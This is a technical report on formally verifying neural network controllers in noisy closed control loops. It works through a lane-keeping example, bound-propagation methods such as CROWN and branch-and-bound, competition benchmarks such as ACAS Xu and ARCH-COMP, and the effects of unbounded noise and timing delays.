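# Formal verification of neural network components in stochastic control loops

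## The control loop, its randomness and what counts as safe

Formal verification of a neural network in a control loop tries to prove mathematically that the machine it controls stays out of danger, or that it fails with at most a stated probability. The machine may be a car keeping its distance from the car ahead, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, or a robot crossing a room. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which seeks a proof that an existing program meets a precise specification, from falsification, which looks for a case where it does not. Failing to find such a case does not prove that the program meets the specification.

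Control is harder than, say, image classification because the network acts many times a second, and each output changes the situation in which it must act next. Meanwhile, random disturbances keep pushing the machine about.

### From a physical system to a Markov process

Engineers call the physical system the plant and the device that chooses its input the controller. Together they form a closed loop, in which each reacts to the other. The plant changes continuously, but a digital controller works in steps. At the start of each sampling period, it measures the plant's state, computes an output, and holds that output constant until the next sample. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, the cruise-control benchmark in a yearly verification competition. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network receives the set speed, the desired time gap,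 the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command.

Because the input stays fixed between samples, the state at the next sample depends only on the present state, the held input and whatever disturbance struck in between. With x(k) for the state at sample k, u(k) for the input and w(k) for the disturbance, the plant becomes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

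The controllers in this report are mostly networks of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) model a robot's controller as a network of this kind. It takes sensor readings as input and outputs a steering command, which is a weighted sum without the cut at zero. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant as long as the same units have positive z.

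Let N stand for the function that the network computes. Putting u(k) = N(x(k)) into the plant equation gives the closed loop:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k)), w(k)).

If the disturbances w(0), w(1), … are independent draws from one distribution, the loop is a Markov process, meaning that its future depends on the past only through the present state. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show how to describe any such system by its transition kernel. For this loop, the kernel P(x, A) is the probability, over draws of w, that f(x, N(x), w) lands in the set A. Given P, it does not matter whether a formula, a lookup table or a network produced the input. But a proof needs bounds on P over whole regions of states, and those bounds depend on the shape of the network.

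Independence is a restrictive assumption. A gust of wind lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so the push at one step helps predict the push at the next. The usual remedy is to add the current gust to the state x and let w stand only for the new randomness in it. A controller with memory can be handled the same way, by adding its memory to x. The equation also assumes that every new output is ready on time, which is false when the controller misses a deadline.

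### A loop small enough to compute by hand

One example will run through the whole report. The plant has a single number as its state, for instance a vehicle's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, in units that put the edge of the lane at 1:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), safe while |x| ≤ 1.

Left alone, the plant is unstable. An offset grows by a fifth at each step, so a vehicle 0.1 off centre leaves the lane after 13 steps even without any disturbance. The controller is a network with two ReLU units:

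u = 1 − ReLU(x+1) + ReLU(x−1).

Throughout the safe set, the first unit is on and the second is off, so u = 1 − (x+1) = −x. The closed loop there is x(k+1) = 0.2x(k) + w(k). In each step, the network removes four fifths of any offset and the disturbance adds a new one. Outside the safe set, the output stays at −1 on the right and +1 on the left.

We use two models of the disturbance w. For probabilities, w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. For worst-case analysis, w can take any value with |w| ≤ 0.1. The bounded model is far milder, since a Gaussian draw exceeds 0.1 in magnitude about three times in four. A worst-case proof in this example is therefore no stronger than a probability bound, because the two assume different disturbances.

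### Checking the network and checking the loop

Open-loop verification proves a property of the network's outputs for a given set of inputs, without modelling the plant. For the lane-keeping network, an engineer might check that the command points left whenever the vehicle is right of centre and vice versa, that the command never exceeds 1 in size, and that a small error in the measured position does not change the command much.

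The network above passes the whole list. It still passes if its output is multiplied by 0.1, so that u = −0.1x on the safe set, and it does better on the last item because it is ten times less sensitive to measurement error. But the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + w(k). Even with no disturbance, a vehicle that starts at 0.5 is out of its lane after eight steps, because each command is in the right direction but too weak to stop the vehicle from moving further out.

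A better check is that 1.2x + u stays within ±0.9 for every safe x, which leaves room for a disturbance of 0.1. The original network passes this check and the weakened one fails. But the 1.2 comes from the plant, and an input-output property establishes whether the closed loop is safe only if it already accounts for the plant's behaviour.

The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories each second, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. It originally stored its advisories in a huge table, which 45 neural networks in an early prototype compressed by a factor of 1000. These networks became a popular test case for open-loop tools, which check properties such as "if an intruder is straight ahead and closing, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*,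 tested the networks in closed loop under assumptions that all favour safety: perfect sensors, instant response to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a run that ended in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

In one of these runs, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the relative bearing wrapped from −π to π. Bak and Tran name that jump in the input as a likely cause. Random testing rarely finds such runs. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 17 unsafe ones when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical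 gap was closing. Bak and Tran proved the loop safe for aircraft flying at 1000 to 1200 feet per second, but for a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before running the network.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety requirement, because errors compound over a long run. Most of the tools it compares nevertheless work one step at a time. Feedback also makes the analysis less precise, because any slack in the bounds on the network's output becomes slack in its next input and so grows from step to step (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report aims to push tools towards closed loops. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks, but the competition's standard problem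 form has no random term.

### Sets of possibilities and probabilities

A proof has to treat two kinds of uncertainty in a control loop differently. Some uncertain quantities have a known distribution, such as gust strength when past records show how often gusts of each strength occur. For others, only the range of possible values is known. Computer scientists call this second kind nondeterminism, and the safe way to handle it is to assume that an adversary always picks the most harmful value.

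*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) gives an example with both random and adversarial uncertainty. Rain fills a water tank, and monthly rainfall follows a normal distribution. Demand can take any value between a and b, with no probabilities assigned to those values. To bound the chance that the tank runs dry within six months, one assumes demand b every month and averages over the rainfall. To bound the chance of an overflow, one assumes demand a instead. With one state variable the worst choice is obvious, but with several variables and nonlinear dynamics it may change from state to state.

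The same approach also works when the distribution is only partly known. For example, the Gaussian disturbance in the lane-keeping loop may have a mean anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, perhaps because the road slopes. A mean fixed at 0.1 or −0.1 roughly doubles the risk at each step and lowers the probability of staying safe for 100 steps from about 0.90 to about 0.80. An adversary that can switch the direction of the push, so that it is always towards the nearer edge, lowers this probability further.

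A worst-case analysis treats noise as a set of possible values and ignores their probabilities. For Gaussian noise that set is the whole real line, so every state is reachable in one step. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) uses probabilistic guarantees for this reason, since under unbounded noise the set that a deterministic guarantee would have to cover is often unbounded too. Bounded noise avoids that problem, but *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) objects that a worst-case analysis discards the statistics and guards against events that hardly ever occur. In the lane-keeping loop, if the Gaussian is cut off at 0.9, or three standard deviations, two extreme pushes in the same direction take the vehicle from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.08. A worst-case analysis correctly reports that the vehicle can leave the lane within two steps,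 although the probability of this is at most about 0.0003.

### Three safety properties

A safety property for a random loop consists of an event and a threshold on its probability. Let S be the safe set and ε the highest failure probability the user will accept.

Over a finite horizon of H steps, the requirement is that x(k) lies in S for every k from 0 to H with probability at least 1 − ε. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, take the lowest probability of staying in S over all permitted initial states. Sun and colleagues instead consider a single step, defining a state as (p, k)-safe if the probability of being in an unsafe place k steps later is at most p. In the lane-keeping loop, the probability of being outside the lane at step 100 is about 0.001, but the probability of being outside it at some point in the first 100 steps is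 about 0.10.

Over an unbounded horizon, x(k) must lie in S for every k, without end, again with probability at least 1 − ε.

A reach-avoid property adds a goal. The state must enter a target set, either within H steps or eventually, and must stay in S until it does. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0.9 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.3. In the Gaussian loop, the vehicle is in the target after one step with probability 0.60. If instead |w| ≤ 0.1, it is certain to be there, because |x| is at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.28. Recent methods, such as the one in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026), handle reach-avoid properties over both finite and infinite horizons.

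### Why "never fails" is usually out of reach

An unbounded horizon differs from a long finite one because the probability that the lane-keeping loop stays safe falls to zero as the number of steps grows. The loop is safest at the centre of the lane, but even there a single Gaussian disturbance takes the vehicle out of the safe set with probability 0.00086. The chance of surviving the next step is therefore at most 0.99914 from any safe state, and the chance of surviving n steps is at most 0.99914 to the power n. This bound is 0.92 for a hundred steps, 0.42 for a thousand and 0.0002 for ten thousand. Tkachev and Abate prove more generally that the survival probability decays geometrically to zero if, for some number m, the risk of leaving the safe set within m steps is bounded away from zero from every safe state.

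The probability of staying safe decays over time unless the safe set contains a part that the state never leaves once inside, which Tkachev and Abate call an absorbing set. With additive Gaussian noise, no bounded safe set contains an absorbing set, whatever the controller, so a better network can slow the decay but not stop it.

For bounded noise, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes that the disturbance can come arbitrarily close to every value in a known bounded set, that the dynamics are continuous and that the safe set is closed and bounded. It shows that, under these assumptions, some initial state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which no permitted disturbance can push the state out of.

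In the lane-keeping loop, if |w| ≤ b and every value in that range is possible, the smallest robust invariant set is the interval whose radius r satisfies r = 0.2r + b, so r = 1.25b. This interval fits into the lane when b is at most 0.8. At b = 0.8 the vehicle stays in its lane forever from any safe start, but at b = 0.81 it eventually leaves with probability 1, although this may take extremely long. For the worst-case model, b = 0.1 gives an interval of radius 0.125, which a vehicle starting at 0 never leaves.

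This sharpness is also a weakness of unbounded-horizon results. Tkachev and Abate show that an arbitrarily small error in the transition kernel can change the probability of lasting safety from 1 to 0. Suppose the |w| ≤ 0.1 model is right except that, at each step, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a disturbance throws the vehicle out of the lane. This error adds about one in ten million to the probability of leaving the lane within 100 steps, but over an infinite horizon it raises that probability to 1. A finite horizon with an explicit threshold is therefore a more realistic target for most physical systems, and most of what follows concerns it.

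### The true survival probability of the example

Laurenti and Lahijanian give a recursion, run backwards in time, for the exact probability that the Gaussian loop survives 100 steps starting from 0. Let V(k, x) be the probability of failure by step 100 for a loop that is in state x at step k. V(100, x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For k < 100, V(k, x) is 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of V(k+1, 0.2x + w) over the Gaussian w. The survival probability is 1 − V(0, 0). In general the recursion can't be computed exactly, because each step requires an average at infinitely many states, but in one dimension a fine grid of points is good enough.

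Until the vehicle first leaves the lane, the state follows 0.2x + w, so assuming that this formula holds everywhere does not change the survival probability. Under this assumption, x(k) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.09 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.04² + …), with k terms in the sum. The variance converges almost immediately to 0.09/0.96 = 0.09375, which gives a standard deviation of 0.306.

The probability of lying beyond ±1 is 0.00086 at the first step, 0.00108 at the second and 0.00109 from then on. Strictly, each figure should be conditional on not having left earlier, but that changes it by less than 0.00001. Multiplying the survival probabilities gives

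0.99914 × 0.99892 × 0.99891⁹⁸ ≈ 0.897,

or about 0.90. A cruder calculation confirms the size: the hundred risks add up to 0.109, and the probability of at least one failure can never exceed that sum, so survival is at least 0.891. The starting point hardly matters, because the controller removes most of any offset in one step. From the very edge of the lane the figure is still 0.894.

The repeated factor 0.99891 is typical of such processes. *Persistence exponents in Markov chains* (2017) studies when the probability of staying in a set shrinks at a fixed rate in the long run, and ties that rate to an eigenvalue of the transition kernel restricted to the set. Here, the probability of survival drops to 0.34 after 1000 steps and halves about every 640 steps, or roughly once a minute at ten steps a second. A risk of about one in a thousand per step would therefore be far too high for a vehicle.

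### Four kinds of guarantee

For most loops, the exact probability of staying safe cannot be computed, so verification methods compute a lower bound instead. A method is sound if every loop it declares safe is safe. Because the bound may be below the true probability, a sound method can be conservative, meaning that it fails to prove some safe loops safe.

Statistical methods also weaken the guarantee because they rely on samples, which may be unrepresentative. Their results therefore carry two probabilities. Wu and colleagues, for instance, certify with confidence 1 − δ that the loop stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The confidence is the probability, over the drawing of the samples, that the procedure does not certify something false. In the table, 0.103 is the true failure probability of the lane-keeping loop over 100 steps.

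| Guarantee | Required knowledge of the disturbance | Form of the result | In the lane-keeping loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A set of possible values | No trajectory leaves the safe set | With \|w\| ≤ 0.1, a start at 0 stays within 0.125 forever |
| Probability bound by finite model | A distribution, or bounds on it | Failure probability at most p, from a model with finitely many states | A sound p is at least 0.103 |
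| Probability bound by certificate | Enough of the distribution to bound an average | Failure probability at most p, from one function of the state | A sound p is at least 0.103 |
| Statistical | Samples | Failure probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | An ε below 0.103 can occur, with probability at most δ |

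## Bounding what a network can do inside the loop

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every trajectory, so proving it means tracking sets of states through the loop. The reachable set at step k contains every state the loop can be in at that step, from any permitted initial state and under any permitted disturbances. If no reachable set up to step H contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for H steps.

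Exact reachable sets usually have too complicated a shape to compute. Tools therefore enclose them in simpler sets such as boxes, which give each state variable a lower and an upper limit. Starting from a box that contains the current state, a tool does the following at each control step:

1. It bounds the network's output over all states in the box.
2. It bounds where the plant can go from the box with those outputs.
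3. It widens the result by the range of the disturbance, which gives the box for the next step.

This is sound because each box contains every state that the loop can reach. It is also conservative. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the analysis is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach any state in the overlap.

### Intervals forget that the controller reacts

Interval propagation takes the least computation of any method for bounding a network's output. It replaces every number in the calculation with a range, which takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones.

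Suppose the vehicle in the lane-keeping loop starts in [−0.5, 0.5] and |w| is at most 0.1. The first ReLU unit receives x + 1, which lies in [0.5, 1.5], and passes it on unchanged. The second receives x − 1, which is always negative, and outputs 0. The command u is therefore between −0.5 and 0.5. The plant's term, 1.2x, is between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding the two ranges and the disturbance gives [−1.2, 1.2], which includes states outside the lane. But the loop computes 0.2x + w, so the true reachable set is [−0.2, 0.2].

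The bounds on the network are exact, because u takes every value in [−0.5, 0.5]. The error comes from adding 1.2x and u with interval arithmetic, which lets x and u vary independently. To reach 1.2, the vehicle would need both 1.2x = 0.6, which happens only at x = 0.5, and u = 0.5, which happens only at x = −0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore treats the controller's corrections as if they could push the vehicle towards the edge.

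The error also compounds. With intervals, a box of radius r grows to radius 1.2r + r + 0.1 = 2.2r + 0.1, whereas the true radius is 0.2r + 0.1. Even if the vehicle starts at 0, the interval radii are 0.1, 0.32, 0.80 and 1.87, so the analysis fails at the fourth step, although the real vehicle always stays within 0.125 of 0.

### Linear bounds keep the dependency

The remedy is to bound the network's output by linear functions of the state instead of by fixed numbers. Most leading verifiers do this with linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), a family of methods that includes the widely used CROWN algorithm. LiRPA finds linear bounds for each operation in the network and composes them from layer to layer (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, *Closing the Loop*, 2026).

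Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need approximating. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and h. The unit is stable if l is at least 0, in which case its output is exactly z, or if h is at most 0, in which case its output is exactly 0. If l is negative and h is positive, the unit is unstable, and its graph bends at 0, so no single line can match it. The usual upper bound is then the line joining the two ends of the graph, h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower bound is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

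Over [−0.5, 0.5], both units of the lane-keeping network are stable, so the upper and lower bounds on u are the same function, −x. The tool substitutes this into the plant equation before it takes any ranges:

1.2x + u + w = 1.2x − x + w = 0.2x + w.

Only now does it insert the limits on x and w, and it obtains exactly [−0.2, 0.2].

Over the wider box [−1.2, 1.2], both units are unstable, and the choice of α strongly affects the bound. With α = 0 for the first unit, the upper bound on 1.2x + u is 2.64, as loose as the interval bound. With α = 1, it is 0.44, which is the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent, and every slope it tries gives a valid bound.

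Linear bounds take more computation than intervals. The tool needs l and h for every unit, and if it also computes these with linear bounds, each layer requires its own pass back to the input. The time then grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and α-CROWN repeats the work at every gradient step. But the calculations are mostly matrix products, which run quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

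### Splitting the units that remain uncertain

Sometimes no choice of slopes gives a tight enough bound. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the lane-keeping command never exceeds 1 over [−1.2, 1.2]. The claim is true, but intervals give an upper bound of 1.2, and even the best slope, α = 1/12, gives 1.017.

Exact splitting removes the approximation by treating each unstable unit as two cases, on and off. Within each combination the network is linear, so the tool can solve the problem exactly, but n unstable units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents each unit's two cases with a zero-or-one variable, so that a general-purpose solver can rule out most combinations early. The verification problem is NP-complete (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

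Branch-and-bound splits only where it has to. It first tries linear bounds on the whole problem. If they fail, it splits one unit or one input range in two, bounds each half again, and continues until it has proved every part or found a real violation. In the example, one split of the first unit is enough:

- If x ≤ −1, both units are off and the command is exactly 1.
- If x ≥ −1, the first unit outputs exactly x + 1, and the linear bound on the second unit gives a command of at most 1.

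Splitting a unit cuts the input range when the network has one input, but with many inputs the condition "this unit is on" cuts the input box at an angle, and ordinary linear bounds cannot use it. An extension called β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound as a penalty term. Branch-and-bound needs one bound calculation per part, and GPUs can handle many parts at the same time. The number of parts can grow exponentially, but it stays small when the first bounds are nearly good enough.

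### Losses from one step to the next

Even with perfect bounds at every step, a tool can lose precision between steps. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. If the tool replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 32 times too wide after ten steps, although the true set has only rotated. The lane-keeping loop does not have this problem because its reachable set is exactly an interval.

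The alternative is to link the steps and express a later state in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances since. For the lane-keeping loop, linking two steps gives x(2) = 0.04x(0) + 0.2w(0) + w(1). This keeps the dependencies across time, but the calculation involves a copy of the network for every step. Many tools therefore use boxes by default and link steps only where the boxes are too loose. Shorter control periods make this harder because the same stretch of time contains more steps.

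Most plants are also nonlinear, so they need their own bounds. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, the forward motion is the speed times the cosine of the heading, and both factors vary over the box. Some tools use sets that fit such motion better than boxes do, such as the polynomial zonotopes in CORA, from the Technical University of Munich. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it can turn with the plant. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these numbers, so it can have curved sides. Other tools, such as OvertPoly, enclose the plant in piecewise linear bounds and put both plant and network into one MILP, which is precise but slow.

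### Working backwards from the goal

An analysis can also work backward from the unsafe set or a goal to find the earlier states that lead there. With a disturbance, the set of states that must lead there differs from the set that may. Take |x| ≤ 0.3 as the goal in the lane-keeping loop with |w| ≤ 0.1. Every state with |x| ≤ 1 reaches the goal in one step whatever the disturbance, and a state as far out as 1.16 can reach it if the disturbance is favourable. A tool needs the "must" set to prove that the loop reaches a goal, and can err only by making that set too small, while proving that the loop avoids danger requires the "may" set, which the tool can only make too large.

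*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. The method runs forwards for at least three quarters of the horizon and backwards for the rest, then compares the sets where the two meet. The forward analysis therefore skips the last steps, when its sets would have had the most time to grow.

The backward analysis is difficult because a network has no simple inverse. To find a "may" set, FaBRIC has to search all states the loop might have come from, and bounds over such a large region are loose. So it computes an enclosure, searches again within it, and repeats until the enclosure stops shrinking. On an aircraft orientation benchmark with six state variables, this made the enclosure about 200 times smaller. For a "must" set, FaBRIC uses sample points to propose a box, then checks the box with a forward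 analysis.

Whether FaBRIC saves time depends on the problem. On the unicycle benchmark, which has four state variables, 50 steps and a controller of 1000 ReLU units, forward analysis alone took 2928 seconds to prove both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe region. FaBRIC proved these separately in 385 and 409 seconds, a total of 794. On TORA, a cart with a rotating weight that also has four state variables, forward analysis took two to three seconds and FaBRIC was several times slower. On the aircraft benchmark, with 10 steps and up to 128 units in each of three layers, FaBRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties.

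### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

The September 2026 paper by Akinwande and colleagues applies branch-and-bound to the plant and the network together. Their tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the controller and the plant for every step. It puts linear bounds on the nonlinear plant terms as well as the ReLU units, so the usual network methods work on both. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a unit or the range of a state variable, at the start or at any later step. It picks the split with the largest estimated improvement.

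The tests used 12 problems on nine systems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, the closed-loop competition whose 2026 edition Sasaki and colleagues describe. All tools analysed the same discrete-time versions. The table lists the eight problems in which the required property holds and the time in seconds taken to prove it.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
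|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | 79 | 3941 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 865 | unsupported | 265 |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 106 | unsupported | 7.4 |
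| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

CLIPPER was between 24 and about 800 times faster than OvertPoly on the three problems that both could solve. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because their dynamics rotate the reachable set and CLIPPER describes each set as an axis-aligned box.

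CLIPPER never selected a ReLU unit to split in any of these problems. On the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 units were unstable in the first pass. Most of the imprecision came from the plant, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

These proofs apply to discrete-time plants, and the result can differ in continuous time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA verified the single pendulum and two other TORA controllers in continuous time, but sampled runs of the discrete versions violate the same requirements. CORA also verified the quadrotor in continuous time, in 30 seconds, whereas none of the tools in CLIPPER's tests could determine whether the discrete version meets its requirement.

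### How large a network, and how large a plant

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives a good idea of what is feasible in open-loop verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3164 of the 3373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second, settling 3108.

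Open-loop tools have become much faster at verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which each have five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The original verification took from seconds to days per property, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems uses image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools solved 20 of 21. The image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 data set have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3072 inputs, and the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 80 per cent of the problems. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these problems and left out the easiest. On a set of classifiers chosen because they are hard to verify, the best result was 63 per cent. Controllers that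 read a few state variables are thus generally easier to verify than controllers that read camera images.

Closed-loop problems are much smaller. ARCH-COMP's 2025 edition had 12 benchmarks, with at most 12 state variables and controllers of a few hundred units. Size alone does not determine the difficulty here either. That year, CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor but failed on the four-variable docking spacecraft. The spacecraft was stable in simulation, but its computed reachable set "explodes over time". For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each initial range to 40 per cent of the intended size.

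How a controller was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of possible states and the other, as is standard, on single points. In continuous time, CORA took 2 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and 423 seconds to verify the standard one. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore consider verification before training the network.

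CLIPPER was also tested on a camera-based loop in which a car must brake before it hits an obstacle. The plant has only two state variables, distance and speed, and a second network generates the images. An earlier study had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1116 of these, but a simple braking-distance calculation that ignores the network already settles 1105 of them. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre GPU.

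### What happens when the noise has no limit

The closed-loop benchmarks provide little evidence about random disturbances. Of the nine systems on which CLIPPER ran, only the unicycle has any disturbance, and it is at most 0.0001. The tool can in principle handle larger bounded disturbances by adding a wider range at every step. But Gaussian noise is unbounded and makes every state reachable in one step, so a worst-case analysis cannot rule out any state.

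One way to handle unbounded noise is to compute the reachable sets only for |w| ≤ c and account separately for the chance that a draw exceeds this limit. If that chance is p at each step and the draws are independent, all H draws stay within the limit with probability (1 − p)ᴴ. If the loop is safe whenever they do, its failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ. This bound grows with H, so keeping it the same over a longer horizon requires a larger c, which makes the reachable sets larger.

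In the lane-keeping loop, the widest cut that keeps the vehicle in its lane indefinitely is c = 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a draw exceeds this with probability 0.0077, and the chance that at least one draw does so over 100 steps is 0.54. This is a sound upper bound on the failure probability, but the true value is 0.103. The bound is loose because every draw above 0.8 counts as a failure, though most are harmless. For example, a draw of 0.85 leaves a vehicle at the centre well inside its lane.

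Moving the cut does not help. To certify a failure probability of 0.2, which the loop easily meets, the cut would have to be at about 0.92, and two pushes of that size in the same direction would take a vehicle from the centre to 1.10, beyond the edge of the lane. More noisy variables make the problem harder, because a plant with six noisy variables draws 600 numbers in 100 steps, and every one has to stay within its limit.

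Cutting off the noise works well when it is small compared with the safety margin. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the cut at 0.8 would be eight standard deviations out, and the bound over 100 steps would be about 10⁻¹³.

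## Timing variation in the control loop

So far, this report has assumed that the controller reads the state and updates its command at the same instant, at perfectly regular intervals. In a real controller, computing a command takes time, and that time varies and sometimes exceeds the sampling period. Late commands do not affect an open-loop proof, because the network still computes the same function, but they change how the closed loop behaves and can make a safe system unsafe.

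### Jitter, latency, delay and missed deadlines

Sampling jitter is variation in the interval between samples. A controller that should read its sensors every 100 milliseconds may read them at intervals of 95 and then 108 milliseconds. Computation latency is the time from reading the sensors to producing a new command. If the latency is the same at every step, the loop has a constant delay. If the new command is not ready when it should take effect, the controller has missed a deadline, and the plant receives a substitute input.

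To see the effect of delays shorter than one step, we need a model of the lane-keeping plant between samples. The simplest one that fits is a linear differential equation under which the offset grows by a fifth per period. If a new command arrives partway through step k, the old one acts until then, and without noise

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + (1 − g)u(k−1) + g·u(k).

The weight g is 1 with no delay, 0.48 with a half-period delay and 0 with a full-period delay. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, give the corresponding equation for any linear plant.

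With a constant delay of half a period, the loop still settles, but the offset shrinks by only about 28 per cent per step instead of 80. With a delay of a whole period, it never settles. A vehicle that starts at 0.5, with a command of −0.5 in force, keeps swinging between about −0.56 and 0.56. An engineer who knows the constant delay can easily correct for it. While the controller computes, it can predict the next state from the present state and the command in force, and base the new command on that prediction. Without noise, this restores the original behaviour exactly.

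A varying delay is harder to correct than a constant one and can do more harm. The lane-keeping loop is stable at every constant delay shorter than one period, but if the delay repeats the sequence 0, 95 and 95 per cent of a period, the offset grows by 2.6 per cent every three steps. A stability proof for the longest constant delay therefore doesn't cover a delay that varies up to that length.

A common remedy is the logical execution time paradigm, in which the controller waits until the start of the next period to apply a command, even if the command is ready earlier. This replaces jitter with a constant delay of one period, as long as the computation never takes longer than that.

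### Why networks make timing less predictable

A plain ReLU network performs the same multiplications whatever its input, so its running time hardly varies on a dedicated processor. Most of the variation comes from the hardware and from how engineers deploy the network. Xu and colleagues note that caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies give modern processors a long tail of running times, in which a few runs take far longer than usual. This makes the true maximum hard to establish. A safe upper bound is also so rarely reached that designing for it leaves much of the processor's capacity unused.

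Neural networks add three further causes of timing variation. Some policies require more computation for some inputs than for others. A controller often shares its graphics processor with other tasks, which can delay it. And some designs run the first layers of a large network on the vehicle and the rest in a data centre, so the latency includes the delay over a communication link.

Measurements from a current robot policy show the scale of the timing variation. *CauSyncVLA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action policy, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. CauSyncVLA has a slow part that encodes the images and a fast part that plans the movements, using a prediction of what the slow part would produce for the current scene. The existing policy π0.5 encodes the images and then plans the movements.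 The table gives times in milliseconds. The typical time is the mean for the model alone and the median in the other rows.

| Setting | Policy | Typical time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | π0.5 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Model alone | VLA-Rolling | 166.5 | 202.1 |
| Model alone | CauSyncVLA | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| Simulated robot, graphics on the same processor | π0.5 | 176.7 | 190.0 |
| Simulated robot, graphics on the same processor | CauSyncVLA | 83.0 | 90.5 |
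| Physical robot arm | π0.5 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| Physical robot arm | CauSyncVLA | 13.2 | 25.5 |

VLA-Rolling takes 1 to 10 refinement steps per plan, which probably explains much of the spread in its times. The simulated robot's times are measured from the observation to the first action, so sharing the processor accounts for only part of the increase.

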